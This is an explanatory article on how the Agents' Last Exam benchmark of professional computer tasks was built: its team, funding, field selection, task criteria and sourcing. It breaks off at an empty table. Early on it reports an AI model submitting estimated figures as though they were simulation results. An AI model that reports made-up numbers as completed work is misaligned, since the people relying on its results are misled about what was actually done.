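# How Agents' Last Exam was built: 1,500 professional tasks in 55 fields of work

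## What Agents' Last Exam is and who built it

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests whether AI systems can carry out professional projects on a computer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released it in June 2026, with several hundred contributors from other universities and from companies. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who introduced the test, describe its tasks as work that practitioners have already completed in their jobs. An AI system receives the starting files, a description of the required result and a computer with the necessary software. It works until it judges that it has finished, and a scoring program then checks the files it has left.

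One task comes from plastics manufacturing, where companies simulate how molten plastic will flow through a mould before they choose the tooling and the process. The AI system gets a ready-made model of a four-cavity mould in Moldex3D, a simulation program, along with a file of process settings and a template listing every measurement it must report. It has to open the right project, apply the settings, run the filling, packing, cooling and warping analyses, and write the pressures, clamping force, cycle times, volume and weight into a results file. The scoring program compares each number with a hidden correct value and accepts a difference of up to 1 percent. When Sun and colleagues ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 on this task, it scored 0.476 out of 1. The model reached the correct set-up in Moldex3D, but some of the numbers it reported were estimates rather than readings from a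 completed simulation.

### The basic terms

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems face the same test. For a long time, most benchmarks for language models consisted of questions, and a person or program marked the model's written answers. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes newer benchmarks in which each task is a whole project, sometimes with several applications running inside it, and a model may take tens or hundreds of actions before anyone grades the outcome.

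An agent is an AI model together with the software, called the harness, that lets it act on a computer over many steps. A language model alone takes in text or images and produces text. The harness gives the model the task and the current state of the computer, carries out the action the model chooses (a click, a typed command, an edit to a file), then returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. On a long job, the harness also condenses the record of earlier steps, because a model can take in only a limited amount at once.

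OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses, and each ALE result measures a harness and a model together, such as Codex running GPT-5.5. The model seems to matter more than the harness. In a talk whose transcript Snorkel AI published on 30 June as *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the paper's lead author, Yiyou Sun, reported that changing the model while keeping the harness moved results by up to 18 points. Switching between reasonable harnesses while keeping the model moved them much less.

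People operate computers through two main kinds of interface. A graphical user interface (GUI) shows windows, menus and buttons on a screen, which the user controls with a mouse and keyboard. A command-line interface (CLI) takes typed commands and returns text. Many agents were built around the command line and cannot see a screen. Others can see and click, but cannot write code, manage files or keep a long job going. ALE is for agents that can do both kinds of work, which Sun and colleagues call generalist computer-use agents. They added "generalist" because people in the industry often use "computer-use agent" to mean one that only clicks through windows.

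An agent is mostly free to choose between the two. Sun mentioned biology tasks in which agents ignored the three-dimensional brain viewer, read the underlying files from the command line and still passed. There are exceptions, such as a sound synthesis task that requires a screenshot as evidence that the agent worked in audio software.

The computer is a virtual machine, which is software that runs on a larger computer and behaves like a separate one, with its own operating system, files and programs. Sun and colleagues use virtual machines so that every attempt at a task starts from the same state. The expert's correct result, or reference output, stays in a folder that the agent cannot open while it works.

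Counts of ALE's size depend on the difference between a task workflow and a task instance. A task workflow is a complete professional procedure with a single scoring program. A task instance is one runnable case of that procedure, with its own input and expected output. In one manufacturing workflow, for example, the agent writes the instructions that guide a computer-controlled cutting machine. That workflow has 18 instances, one for each workpiece, and the same program scores them all. When Sun and colleagues write "task", they nearly always mean an instance, so the benchmark's roughly 1,500 tasks in 55 fields of work can include many cases of the same kind of job.

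### The team, its funders and the dates

The project is based at Berkeley's Center for Responsible and Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI), which the notice for its *Summit on Decentralization & AI 2025* describes as a campus-wide, multidisciplinary centre. Sun is a researcher there. Dawn Song, the last-named core contributor and one of the paper's two corresponding authors, is a professor of computer science and co-directs the centre. Her interests include AI safety and security, privacy, agents and decentralization technology, according to *Dawn Song*, a Schmidt Sciences fellowship profile. Sun and Song are two of the paper's eight core contributors, who are part of a larger group responsible for organising and running the project. A later benchmark page by Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam*, also names the RDI Foundation as co-leader.

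An advisory committee of 15 people helped the team find specialists in each field. Sun and colleagues describe it as a committee of industry practitioners, but only two members work at companies. They are Yamini Rangan of HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, and Bradley Rothenberg of nTop, which makes engineering design software. Twelve of the others work at universities, five of them at Berkeley, and one works at SciLifeLab, a Swedish research centre. The academics cover many subjects, including climate science, neuroscience, architecture, transport engineering and games research. Their presence is good evidence that the team could reach specialists in those subjects, but weaker evidence that it knew what happens day to day in a factory or an accounts department.

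The paper lists several hundred data contributors by name below the committee. Version 4 has 118 numbered entries for the affiliations of the contributors and the team, though a few are labels such as "Independent Researcher". Most of the entries are universities. The rest include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, the drug company AstraZeneca, the US National Institutes of Health and two California high schools.

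The number of experts among these people is less clear. Sun and colleagues write "250+" in the abstract and introduction, and "300+" in the passage that compares ALE with earlier benchmarks. Snorkel AI published the lower number on 9 June and the higher one on 30 June. Perhaps contributors kept joining and the authors updated only one passage. They do not explain the difference or define who counts as an expert.

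Three organisations gave what the paper calls financial and credit support: the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, a philanthropic funder of brain research, and two AI companies, Snorkel AI and UniPat AI. Snorkel AI paid through a grant programme for open benchmarks, and two of its staff, Amanda Dsouza and the co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, belong to the group that organised and ran the project. The company also publishes its own ALE leaderboard. Its accounts of the benchmark are useful because they include dates and plain explanations, but they come from a participant in the project.

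Sun and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 3 June 2026. Snorkel AI's public announcement, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), followed six days later and invited specialists to submit more tasks. Version 4 of the paper is dated 27 October. Some of the paper's numbers changed between versions, so any figure for ALE's size or results needs a date.

At the launch in June 2026, the best agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, earned full credit on about a quarter of the tasks, and the average for all agents on the hardest group was 2.6%. Stronger models have since raised the top score to 47.5% on a revised set of tasks that Snorkel AI listed in November.

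### Why they built it

Sun and colleagues write that AI systems had beaten world champions at games, solved olympiad mathematics problems and won programming contests, but that their effect on economic output had been "surprisingly muted". They call this a utility problem and argue that it is largely a problem of evaluation, because researchers improve what they can measure. Once a field has a widely used test with definite results, progress tends to speed up and products often follow. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that gave computer vision a common target. Finance, law, electrical engineering and manufacturing have had no comparable test, and ALE is meant to supply one.

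Existing benchmarks for agents concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which Sun estimated in the June talk to be about 7% of the US job market. Sun acknowledged that much of the other 93% is physical work that no software agent could do, but management, finance, law and engineering all include a lot of work that people do entirely on computers.

The paper also explains why nobody had built such a test already. Long, authentic projects are expensive to collect because they have to come from people who use the real software in real organisations. Covering many industries requires experts in all of them. The results are also hard to mark, since a finished job might be a spreadsheet, a video, a report or a 3D model. Some earlier benchmarks avoided these difficulties by using shorter tasks or invented scenarios, and others by keeping to a few fields. Two of the most similar benchmarks,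 OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, use substantial professional work but depend on human experts to grade it, which is slow and costly. The Berkeley team wanted realistic work from a much wider range of fields that a program could mark.

This argument depends on its first step, the claim that weak evaluation is what holds back AI's economic effect. Sun and colleagues support the claim with the history of ImageNet and offer no economic data. Firms may also be slow to adopt AI because of cost, legal liability or the trouble of reorganising work around it, and a better benchmark would not change any of these. Even if the claim is wrong, there is still a case for building ALE, because developers pay attention to benchmarks and the existing ones left most office and studio work untested.

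Accounts of what a high score would mean differ in a similar way. According to the paper, an agent that mastered tests like this one would be good enough for real industrial adoption. Snorkel AI was more careful in its announcement, describing ALE as a measure of whether agents complete tasks, not a forecast of what will happen to jobs. The narrower reading is easier to defend because each task comes with its files assembled and its goal written down, and in many jobs that preparation is a good part of the work.

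### The name

Agents' Last Exam takes its name from Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier benchmark of expert-level academic questions. Sun and colleagues give the word "last" two meanings. The first is a threshold of competence, in that an agent that passes has shown it can do sustained work in a profession, whereas a question-and-answer test would show only that it knows about the profession. The second is a frontier of difficulty, as the tasks are meant to be at the edge of what current systems can reliably do.

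The two meanings become harder to reconcile over time. As agents improve, a fixed set of tasks stops testing the limits of their ability, and the team plans to replace the public tasks about every six months, which conflicts with calling the exam the last. Sun seems to have noticed the problem. In the June talk, Sun restated both meanings and called the framing intentional, but began by expressing regret about the name. Sun said that "Agent's First Exam" would have been better, because the benchmark was a first genuine attempt to test the workflows that experts perform and was "definitely not the last".

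## How the 55 fields of work were chosen

Sun and colleagues at Berkeley started ALE's list of fields from the US government's classification of occupations. They removed the jobs that people do mostly away from a computer, grouped the rest by kind of work, and then added a few newer areas of research. They call the 55 resulting fields subdomains and sort them into 13 larger domains.

### Occupations, subdomains and domains

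US federal agencies use the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) to count workers by type of job. It lists 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code and a short definition. Jobs that involve much the same work belong to the same occupation, whoever the employer is, so an accountant at a hospital and one at a steelworks have the same occupation.

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a database built on the SOC and sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes what people in each occupation do and what skills and tools they need. It also divides some SOC occupations more finely. For instance, registered nurses have a single SOC code, but O*NET has separate entries for acute care nurses and several other specialities. Version 30.2, which the Berkeley team used, has 1,016 entries.

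A subdomain is a field of work that the team defined for ALE. It usually covers several occupations with similar subjects, methods and finished products. A domain, such as business and finance, is a group of related subdomains.

A single ALE subdomain can therefore cover several occupations, so 55 is not the number of occupations in ALE. For example, the public tasks in accounting and finance include preparing a US tax return, rebuilding Apple's balance sheet from its annual report, and writing a memo on whether a private equity firm should invest in the security company Zscaler. The SOC lists tax preparers, accountants and investment analysts as separate occupations.

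Version 4 of the paper uses "sub fields", "subdomains" and "industries" for the same 55 fields, and Snorkel AI uses "sub-industries", which adds to the confusion. "Industry" is the most misleading term because an industry is a group of employers that make or sell similar things, whereas the SOC classifies workers.

### From 1,016 entries to 55 subdomains

The team first removed work that no agent could do on a computer. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a fixed prompt to classify the O*NET entries by whether the core of each job was digital. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. This left 117 occupation codes, or about one for every nine original entries.

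A fixed prompt at zero temperature treats every occupation the same way, so someone who repeats the process should get nearly the same list, but that doesn't make the list correct. GPT-4o mini was a cheap model even when it was new, and a stronger one might have classified some occupations differently.

The team would also find it much harder to notice an occupation the model had wrongly dropped than one it had wrongly kept. Specialists would struggle to think of tasks for an occupation that involves little computer work, which would alert the team to the mistake. But nobody would look for tasks in a dropped occupation, and the final list wouldn't show that anything was missing.

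A test that keeps or removes whole occupations is most likely to exclude computer work when a job mixes physical and digital tasks. In the June talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun gave driving as an example of a job outside the scope of agents. Driving is easy to classify, but a construction manager's job is harder because much of it happens on site, while scheduling, estimating costs and ordering materials are all done on a computer.

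The second step was to group the 117 codes by field, method and work product, which produced 51 subdomains with a little over two codes each on average. Sun and colleagues wanted to group occupations that rely on similar software. This makes sense for a benchmark because people with different job titles often produce the same kind of file in the same program, so testing every code separately would have meant collecting many near-duplicate tasks. But subdomains have no natural size. Business and finance has at least eight, and a team that had merged actuarial work with accounting, or split tax from auditing, would have ended up with a different total and an equally defensible list.

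The last step added work that the SOC covers poorly or not at all. The classification dates from 2018, and some technical fields have developed since. The team consulted research roadmaps and added four "frontier" subdomains to the existing 51, for a total of 55. They also made seven extensions, which must have widened existing subdomains, since the four additions account for the whole increase. The planning documents in the paper's bibliography include the strategic plan of the US National Institutes of Health, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a federal framework for managing AI risks.

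Sun gave a slightly different account in the talk, starting from the 867 SOC occupations instead of the 1,016 O*NET entries. The SOC list is a less detailed version of the same classification. Sun also mentioned two added fields, not four, and described them as being "on the AI side", so the other two may lie outside AI. The total was still 55.

These additions tilt the list towards research because they all came from science policy, whereas the first 51 subdomains came from labour statistics. Most of the advisory committee also work at universities, which probably added to the tilt. A research roadmap is useful for predicting what laboratories will be doing in a few years, but it is a poor guide to new kinds of work in offices, shops or local government.

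### A US list without economic weights

The SOC reflects how American employers divide up work, and other countries do it differently. England, for example, has solicitors and barristers where the SOC has only lawyers. The grouping step removes much of this problem, because a broad legal subdomain can hold tasks from either profession.

The tasks are less American than the classification. In one, the agent has to extract details of technical staff from the annual reports of 1,500 Chinese companies. Another concerns the Shanghai Stock Exchange's rules on automated trading, and a third uses ten years of crop records for French farmland. The American starting point probably matters most in the screening, which excluded occupations that are missing from O*NET or that Americans do with less software than people elsewhere.

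Sun and colleagues say they wanted broad and representative coverage, and elsewhere write that they avoided selecting industries "ad hoc or by economic ranking". They do not argue the point further, but a plausible defence is that ranking fields by output or wages would have left out many small ones that no benchmark had tested before.

Because of this choice, fields of very different sizes each count as one subdomain. Quantum computing is one and so is accounting and finance, although far more people work in the second. The main result for each agent is the share of tasks it passes, with no adjustment for how many people do that kind of work or what they earn. A pass rate of 40% therefore does not mean that an agent could do 40% of computer-based jobs, or 40% of the work in them. Using ALE to estimate AI's effect on economic output would first require attaching employment or wage figures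 to the subdomains. The occupation codes behind the original 51 subdomains would make that possible for them, but the four frontier subdomains have no codes of their own.

### What the domains contain

The examples below come from ten of the 13 domains.

| Domain | Examples of subdomains |
|---|---|
| Business and finance | Accounting and finance; actuarial and risk modelling; sales and marketing; supply chain and logistics |
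| Computing and mathematics | Software engineering; cybersecurity and digital forensics; quantum computing |
| Engineering | Aerospace and mechanical engineering; manufacturing; robotics and autonomous systems |
| Visual and media arts | Motion and visual effects; graphic, visual and product design |
| Life sciences | Genomics and sequence analysis; cell and imaging biology |
| Health and medicine | Clinical informatics |
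| Physical sciences | Earth and atmospheric sciences; materials design |
| Legal | Litigation support and discovery; legal research |
| Education and information | Educational technology; library and information science |
| Agriculture and environment | Precision agriculture |

Social sciences and transportation are also domains. Sports comes under a leftover label, "Other", and one of its tasks is to reconstruct a professional game of Go from a picture of the final board. When Snorkel AI announced the benchmark in June, it summarized the fields for readers in seven broader groups that do not match the paper's domains. One group, for example, combines life sciences and medicine.

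Every subdomain has at least one task, but some have many more than others. There are 1,490 task instances in version 4 of the paper, including some expert submissions that still await a final quality check. That is an average of about 27 per subdomain. A single manufacturing workflow, for computer-controlled cutting, accounts for 18 instances, one for each workpiece. Transportation has so few public tasks that Sun and colleagues left it out when they compared agents' scores by domain.

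The public set is also uneven. Its roughly 150 tasks average fewer than three per subdomain, but accounting and finance has at least six.

The subdomains also overlap. In one public task, the agent has to reconstruct the five Fama-French factors, figures that investors and academics use to explain the returns on shares. The task is in enterprise analytics and planning, although ALE has a subdomain called quantitative finance and trading. A Tesla equity research workbook is in enterprise analytics too. In another task, the agent looks for contradictions between four regulatory filings about a sale of shares. It is under litigation support, but a bank or an acquiring company might do the same work before any dispute arose.

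Each of these choices can be defended, but moving one or two tasks can change the number of tasks in a subdomain or an agent's average score there. Scores for a whole domain are less affected, because most of the doubtful cases are between subdomains of the same domain.

### Mapping the work inside a field

Sun and colleagues report that, to decide which jobs to turn into tasks, expert advisory committees mapped the "workflow landscape" of each field and looked for economically meaningful families of work within it. A landscape describes how a project moves from one specialist to the next, what files each produces, and what tends to go wrong when the work changes hands. The paper's four examples cover manufacturing, molecular design, 3D and animation work, and robotics.

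In the talk, Sun explained the idea with an example from manufacturing. Suppose a company wants to make a plastic shell for a phone. Someone first turns a flat engineering drawing into a 3D model. An engineer then runs a mould-flow simulation to predict where the shell might fail under heat. After that, another specialist writes the path that a computer-controlled machine will follow as it cuts the piece, and has to make sure the tool never collides with anything.

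Each stage uses a file from the one before, so an error in the 3D model can pass unnoticed into the simulation and then the cutting. Each stage also produces something a program can check, such as a table of pressures or the shape of the finished part. ALE's mould-flow and cutting tasks come from the later stages of this chain. Sun said that the team worked directly with manufacturers and got real workflows and data from them, which partly makes up for the shortage of industrial members on the advisory committee.

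The robotics landscape shows how many kinds of specialists a single subdomain can contain. Work begins with a specification of the task, such as picking up a part or following a route through a confined space. Mechanical engineers define the robot's body and joint limits. Perception engineers calibrate the sensors, and controls engineers tune the robot's responses and design its safety controllers. Other specialists plan its movements and decide how it should behave when something fails. Simulation engineers maintain a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot, and safety engineers check the whole system against a list of hazards.

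The recurring risk is that the real robot will behave differently from the simulated one. A sensor may sit at a slightly different angle than in the simulation, or a joint may respond more slowly. When this happens, the team compares the records from each stage to find the wrong assumption, then corrects the simulation, the controller or the robot's learned behaviour before trying again.

This kind of map helps people who are collecting tasks see which parts of a profession they have not yet covered. If every robotics submission concerned motion planning, for example, the gap in sensor calibration would be obvious. The map is less useful as evidence that the finished benchmark represents the field. The robotics map contains no estimate of how often each kind of work comes up, how long it takes or what it is worth to an employer, which are the things that would make a family of workflows "economically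 meaningful". The paper also counts tasks by subdomain, not by stage. Two of the hardest public tasks involve training a humanoid robot to move at a set speed and rebuilding a tabletop scene in the 3D program Blender. Both are plausible robotics work, but they do not cover most of the stages on the map.

### Comparing ALE with earlier benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also used the 55 subdomains to measure the breadth of other benchmarks, which have their own categories. These are academic subjects in MMLU, a large set of exam questions; code repositories in SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to open-source software; applications in OSWorld, a test of using desktop programs; and occupations in GDPval. A classifier that relied partly on a language model matched these categories to ALE's subdomains, and the team counted how many of the 55 each benchmark covered.

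| Benchmark | Type of task | Approximate number of tasks | Subdomains reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 16,000 | 26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 2,500 | 20 |
| GDPval | Professional projects | 200 | 16 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 250 | 14 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 500 | 8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 100 | 6 |
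| SWE-bench | Software repairs | 2,000 | 5 |
| OSWorld | Use of desktop programs | 400 | 5 |
| WebArena | Use of websites | 800 | 4 |
| PinchBench | Office and coding help | 50 | 3 |
| ALE | Professional projects | 1,500 | 55 |

According to the paper, 16 earlier benchmarks together do not cover 13 of the 55 subdomains (a number unrelated to ALE's 13 domains). Manufacturing is presumably one of the missing fields, since Sun said in the talk that it was absent from earlier tests. Readers cannot easily check the total of 13 because the paper's comparison table lists only 11 earlier benchmarks. One of them, a test of general assistants called GAIA, has no coverage figure because it does not divide its questions by field.

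The comparison favours ALE because the Berkeley team defined the 55 fields and then recruited people to supply tasks for them. A score of 55 out of 55 therefore mostly shows that the recruiting worked. OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations for their contribution to US economic output, and a comparison by share of output might put GDPval much closer to ALE, or even ahead of it. SWE-bench has a low count because it covers only software.

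The counting rule is also generous, because a single task is enough to cover a field. This helps every benchmark in the table, but it most helps those with few tasks per field. GDPval has about 12 tasks for each subdomain it covers, and the Remote Labor Index has about 18. ALE has about 27 in total per subdomain, but most are private, and the public set has fewer than three. One of ALE's three difficulty tiers, Full-Spectrum, exists to guarantee at least one task in every field. Outside researchers who want to know how well an agent does accounting might therefore learn more from a narrower benchmark with more accounting tasks.

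Another weakness of counting fields is that the count measures only the range of topics in a benchmark. MMLU is near the top of the table and covers more of the 55 fields than any earlier test of professional work, yet it consists of exam questions. The classifier matched subjects, so a question about contract law can count towards legal work even though nobody drafts or reviews a contract. The table's description of the tasks therefore matters as much as the count. ALE's lead is larger over the tests that use real projects than over MMLU.

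Matching categories instead of individual tasks must also have caused some errors. People in accounting, human resources and chemistry laboratories all use spreadsheets, so deciding which of these fields an OSWorld spreadsheet task covers takes judgment. A different model or a stricter prompt would probably change several of the totals by a few fields.

Even so, errors of that size would not overturn the main result, which is that ALE covers a much wider range of computer-based work than the earlier benchmarks in the table. To match ALE, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would each need more than three times as many subdomains, and the computer-use tests would need about ten times as many. How deeply ALE tests any one field depends on the tasks that specialists submitted.

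## What counted as an acceptable task and who supplied it

Sun and colleagues required each task to follow real professional practice (representativeness), amount to a substantial piece of work (complexity) and produce something that a program or a clear set of questions could check (verifiability). They used these requirements to accept or reject proposals that people submitted through ALE's public website.

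### The three criteria

A representative task should follow a procedure that an expert would recognise and use the software that the expert would choose for it. In the paper's example, architects turning a two-dimensional blueprint into a 3D model would typically choose SolidWorks or Rhino over AutoCAD, a design program best known for flat drawings. A proposal built around AutoCAD would therefore not be representative, even if its finished model were perfect.

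The example also shows that the criterion is hard to define precisely. In the June talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun repeated the example but named structural engineers instead of architects. SolidWorks is mainly for mechanical engineers, and many architects would use a program made for buildings, such as Revit. Software choices differ between professions and firms, so "the software experts use" may in practice mean the software one expert uses. Sun mainly worried that tasks might rest on an assumption five years out of date, which a working specialist is well placed to prevent.

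To count as complex, a task must be a whole workflow rather than a single action. Applying a colour filter in DaVinci Resolve, a video-editing program, is too small because it is one local edit. Putting a running cheetah into footage of a race is acceptable. The editor has to follow the movement in the shot (tracking), cut the cheetah out of its original background frame by frame (rotoscoping), layer it into the race (compositing) and match the colours so that everything looks filmed by one camera. These steps depend on each other. For example, careful colour matching will not fix a ragged outline.

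Accounts differ on how long a task should take. Sun and colleagues ask for "substantial time" in their criteria, and their table of benchmarks lists ALE's tasks as taking hours to weeks. Snorkel AI told potential contributors in June that a task should take an expert days, not minutes.

Some of the public tasks look closer to the lower end. In one, the agent places a bird filmed against a green screen over another background to match a reference picture. In another, it examines nine chest X-rays and decides which of two readers better marked an area of collapsed lung. An experienced editor or radiologist could probably finish either within a working day. The paper gives no completion times for individual tasks, so it is unclear how many would meet the stricter standard. Preparation may explain part of the gap, since the agent starts with the files already gathered and the goal already set.

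Verifiability means that the output can be checked objectively. Ideally, a program compares the finished work directly with the reference output and gives the same result every time. Where an exact match is impossible, the judgement must still be based on something measurable in the files. Sun and colleagues reject the request "Design an RPG game with monsters" because countless different games would satisfy it, and suggest having the agent rebuild a particular existing game instead. Snorkel AI told contributors that work with "infinite valid outputs" is not suitable.

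### Where the criteria conflict

Asking an agent to rebuild an old game makes the result easy to check, but it also makes the task less representative, because game studios mostly make new games. The same thing happens elsewhere in creative work. The paper describes an animation project as starting from a script, a storyboard and a brief about the intended look, after which concept artists establish the visual style. In the public animation task, Sun and colleagues give the agent a finished character model and a video of the motion to copy, and they require the character's skeleton to include 19 bones with exact names. Animators do work from reference footage, but here someone else has already made nearly all the creative decisions.

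A storyboard task among Snorkel AI's samples is more open-ended. The agent plans a video shot by shot, and its score depends partly on how well the plan follows a reference shot list. The agent would lose marks for departing from that list, even if a director might prefer the result.

Complexity and verifiability also conflict. Longer projects contain more choices with several defensible answers, so two good experts may produce results that no program could usefully compare. One remedy is to settle those choices in the instructions. In one public task, for example, the agent has to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a MIDI file, which stores the notes as data. The instructions include the title, the composer, the tempo and a list of 27 instruments. A musician who transcribes by ear has to work out the tempo and the instruments, which is a good part of the skill.

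Some kinds of work, such as open-ended design, advice and negotiation, hardly fit. Snorkel AI's sample legal tasks include calculating fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. Lawyers do this, but they also bargain with the other side and advise clients on whether to settle. Two good lawyers may disagree about a settlement, and the client may not learn for years who was right. Negotiation requires another party, but an ALE agent gets only files and software.

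ALE does include some advice, such as a memo on whether a private equity firm should invest in Zscaler, because it can score a written report with a list of specific questions. It is easier to check with such questions that a memo covers the right facts than that its recommendation is wise.

ALE's tasks therefore represent the checkable part of each field. That part is probably large in accounting, where figures have to reconcile, and much smaller in design or management. Sun and colleagues do not estimate its size for any field. Without an estimate, an employer would learn something about an agent's document work from a high score on the legal tasks, but very little about its ability to give legal advice.

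In the talk on Snorkel AI's site, Sun replied that the team can redesign many tasks that seem impossible to check. A task can ask the agent to reproduce an existing result instead of inventing something new. Experts can also define a range of acceptable values, with full credit for any answer inside it. A program can also test a result against constraints, as it does for computer-controlled cutting, where many tool paths are acceptable as long as nothing collides and the finished shape is right.

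This works well for problems with many correct solutions, provided experts would use the same tests to recognise a correct one. It does not help when experts disagree about the tests, or when the job is to decide what to make.

### How the team found contributors

Sun and colleagues wanted tasks from people who do the work, so they ruled out ordinary crowdsourcing. The advisory committee led the search for specialists, who then submitted proposals through a form on the project's website. In the form, the team asked for the specialists' own past projects that had taken days or weeks. AI tools on the site helped the specialists turn their old files into complete proposals.

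Snorkel AI's June announcement described two ways to take part. Domain experts could supply a workflow and its data without writing code, while researchers and engineers could build a complete test themselves. The second route must have brought in more tasks, but it was open to people whose main skill is building tests and who may know the job less well.

Contributors whose tasks entered the benchmark could qualify as co-authors of the paper. Snorkel AI also mentioned cash awards for "high-impact contributions" from a pool of more than $100,000. An even split of $100,000 over roughly 1,500 tasks would be about $67 per task, which is not much for a professional who has to document several days' work. Co-authorship was probably the bigger attraction for most people, and it matters far more to a doctoral student than to an accountant or a mould designer.

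Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark ALE is named after, also offered prize money. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 experts competed for $500,000 by contributing to the exam's 2,500 questions, or about $200 per question. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, which suited a test of academic knowledge. ALE had less money and needed tasks from people who work in offices, studios and factories, few of whom are rewarded for publishing papers.

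Another obstacle for employees is that the files from a finished project usually belong to the employer or a client, who may not want them in a benchmark. University researchers often have more freedom to share their data, and some have already published it.

### External and commissioned tasks

Not every task came through the open call. Sun and colleagues divide the 1,490 task instances in version 4 into 960 external submissions and 530 commissioned tasks, which are more than a third of the total. The paper uses the word "commissioned" only once, in a chart caption, and does not define it. The project's June 2026 home page, which invites experts to contribute and lists the rewards, does not use the word.

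The word ordinarily means that the team asked someone to produce particular tasks, perhaps for a fee. The team may have approached specialists in fields that the open call had missed, which would help explain how all 55 subdomains came to have at least one task. Or engineers close to the project may have written some tasks to order. A specialist could still have supplied an old project, but an engineer would more likely have had to invent one.

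The chart sorts external submissions by their first-review verdict but shows no verdicts for the commissioned tasks. Perhaps those tasks skipped that review because the team had already agreed on what it wanted.

The paper also gives 960 as the total number of task workflows, which suggests another possibility. Each workflow may have begun with one case from an outside expert, and the team may then have made or ordered the other 530 instances as further cases of the same procedures. That would be fairly harmless, because the procedures would still come from practitioners even if the particular workpieces or datasets did not. Nothing in the paper settles which reading is right, so it is unclear how much of ALE is based on finished professional work.

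### Tasks built from public sources

When comparing ALE with earlier benchmarks, Sun and colleagues write that every ALE task comes from a real project that a practitioner completed. Snorkel AI also said that each task was a project an expert had "already shipped". The commissioned tasks and another passage in the paper cast some doubt on this.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues describe "source-grounded" tasks, in which public papers, datasets, standards or workflow documents may supply the input files, the labels the agent has to use, or the reference material for scoring. They cite two papers on ship monitoring as examples, one using cameras at sea and the other combining several kinds of data on inland waterways.

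The public tasks include several that seem to fit this description. The nine chest X-rays come from the US National Institutes of Health. Sun and colleagues do not say whether two radiologists disagreed about those images or whether someone drew the competing boxes for the test. One of the hardest tasks is named "obermeyer_bias_reproduction", presumably after a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care.

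Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page on the revised public set, describes a similar task in cancer research. The agent downloads public data on lung cancer patients, groups the patients by the state of their KRAS gene and compares how long each group survived. The task is realistic because cancer researchers routinely analyse public datasets. A published analysis can also reasonably count as a completed project, although the person who submitted the task may not have done the analysis.

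Two other public tasks are harder to reconcile with the claim. In the first, the agent prices options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. It must check its simulation against the Black-Scholes formula, then price an option that the holder can exercise early, and finally one that depends on five assets. Snorkel AI calls this a "three-tier" benchmark in its summary, and the rising difficulty makes it more like a course assignment than a job for a client.

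The second is a cybersecurity task that Sun and colleagues call "snake_crackme". A crackme is a small program that someone writes so that other people can practise taking software apart to find a hidden code. Security analysts learn useful skills from these puzzles, but the puzzles are written as exercises.

When a benchmark uses public material, outsiders can inspect that material, no client's secrets are exposed, and other researchers may already have checked the correct answer. But an agent may find a published answer online, or the answer may have been in its model's training data. Research datasets also tend to be tidier than the folders an employee inherits from a colleague.

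It would be safer to claim that ALE's tasks resemble professional work and that many of them come from projects the contributors had finished. The original claim has some basis, since Sun told the audience in June that the starting material included factory blueprints and datasets from research laboratories. The paper does not give the number of source-grounded tasks, but the team keeps a record of the sources with each one and could publish a count.

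### Who the contributors were

The 118 affiliations listed at the back of the paper by Sun and colleagues give a rough picture of who took part. About 76 are universities and 29 are companies or investment funds. Of the several hundred data contributors, roughly 40 list a company or fund, about 40 describe themselves as independent, and most of the rest are at universities.

The companies come from a narrow range of industries. At least half make software or AI products, and most of the others are banks, funds or financial data firms. The list has no obvious law firm, accountancy practice, architecture office or film studio. Most companies are listed because of one or two people. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase each have a single data contributor, which does not show that either bank supplied files or endorsed the benchmark.

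The description of the project's mailing list, Berkeley RDI's *agenthle-news*, uses an earlier name for the benchmark, Agent-HLE, and credits "100+ industry partners". The paper names fewer than a third as many companies, though others may have helped without being named, possibly including the manufacturers Sun mentioned in the talk. Snorkel AI's site refers instead to experts at more than 100 institutions, which fits the published list much better.

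Contributors who list a university address may still have practical experience. Several of the listed institutions run hospitals, and a doctoral student may have spent years at an engineering firm. In research fields, university scientists are the practitioners, so a neuroscientist is the right person to supply a brain-imaging task. The independent contributors could include freelance artists and designers. The list counts people, who may each have supplied anywhere from one task to dozens, so it doesn't show what share of the tasks came from universities.

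The subjects of the public tasks are consistent with a strong academic influence. In the revised set of 122 tasks, Snorkel AI counts 45 in health and medicine, the life sciences and the physical sciences combined, 19 in business and finance, two in law and one in the social sciences. Recruitment may explain this mix, but so may the many scientific fields in the list of 55 and the fact that the team cannot release every task it holds.

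The tasks are therefore most likely to be typical of scientific research and computing, where the contributors do this work themselves. In accounting, marketing or manufacturing, a task may be technically sound but still differ from employees' everyday work. The team could test this by showing the tasks to practitioners outside the project and asking how often, and in what form, they do such work, but Sun and colleagues don't report doing so.

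## How a task was written, reviewed and made runnable

A specialist's finished project needs more work before it can serve as a test. The files may be in several folders, the client's wishes may be in an old email, and nobody has written down how close another person's result must come to count as correct. In the June talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun said that the hard part of building ALE was translating professional intent into a scorable task, not collecting prompts. Specialists described their projects in a form, engineers turned each form into a program, and reviewers checked the work at two points.

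### The five parts of a submission

Every submission has five parts. The table shows them for the plastic-moulding task.

| Part | What the specialist supplies | In the moulding task |
|---|---|---|
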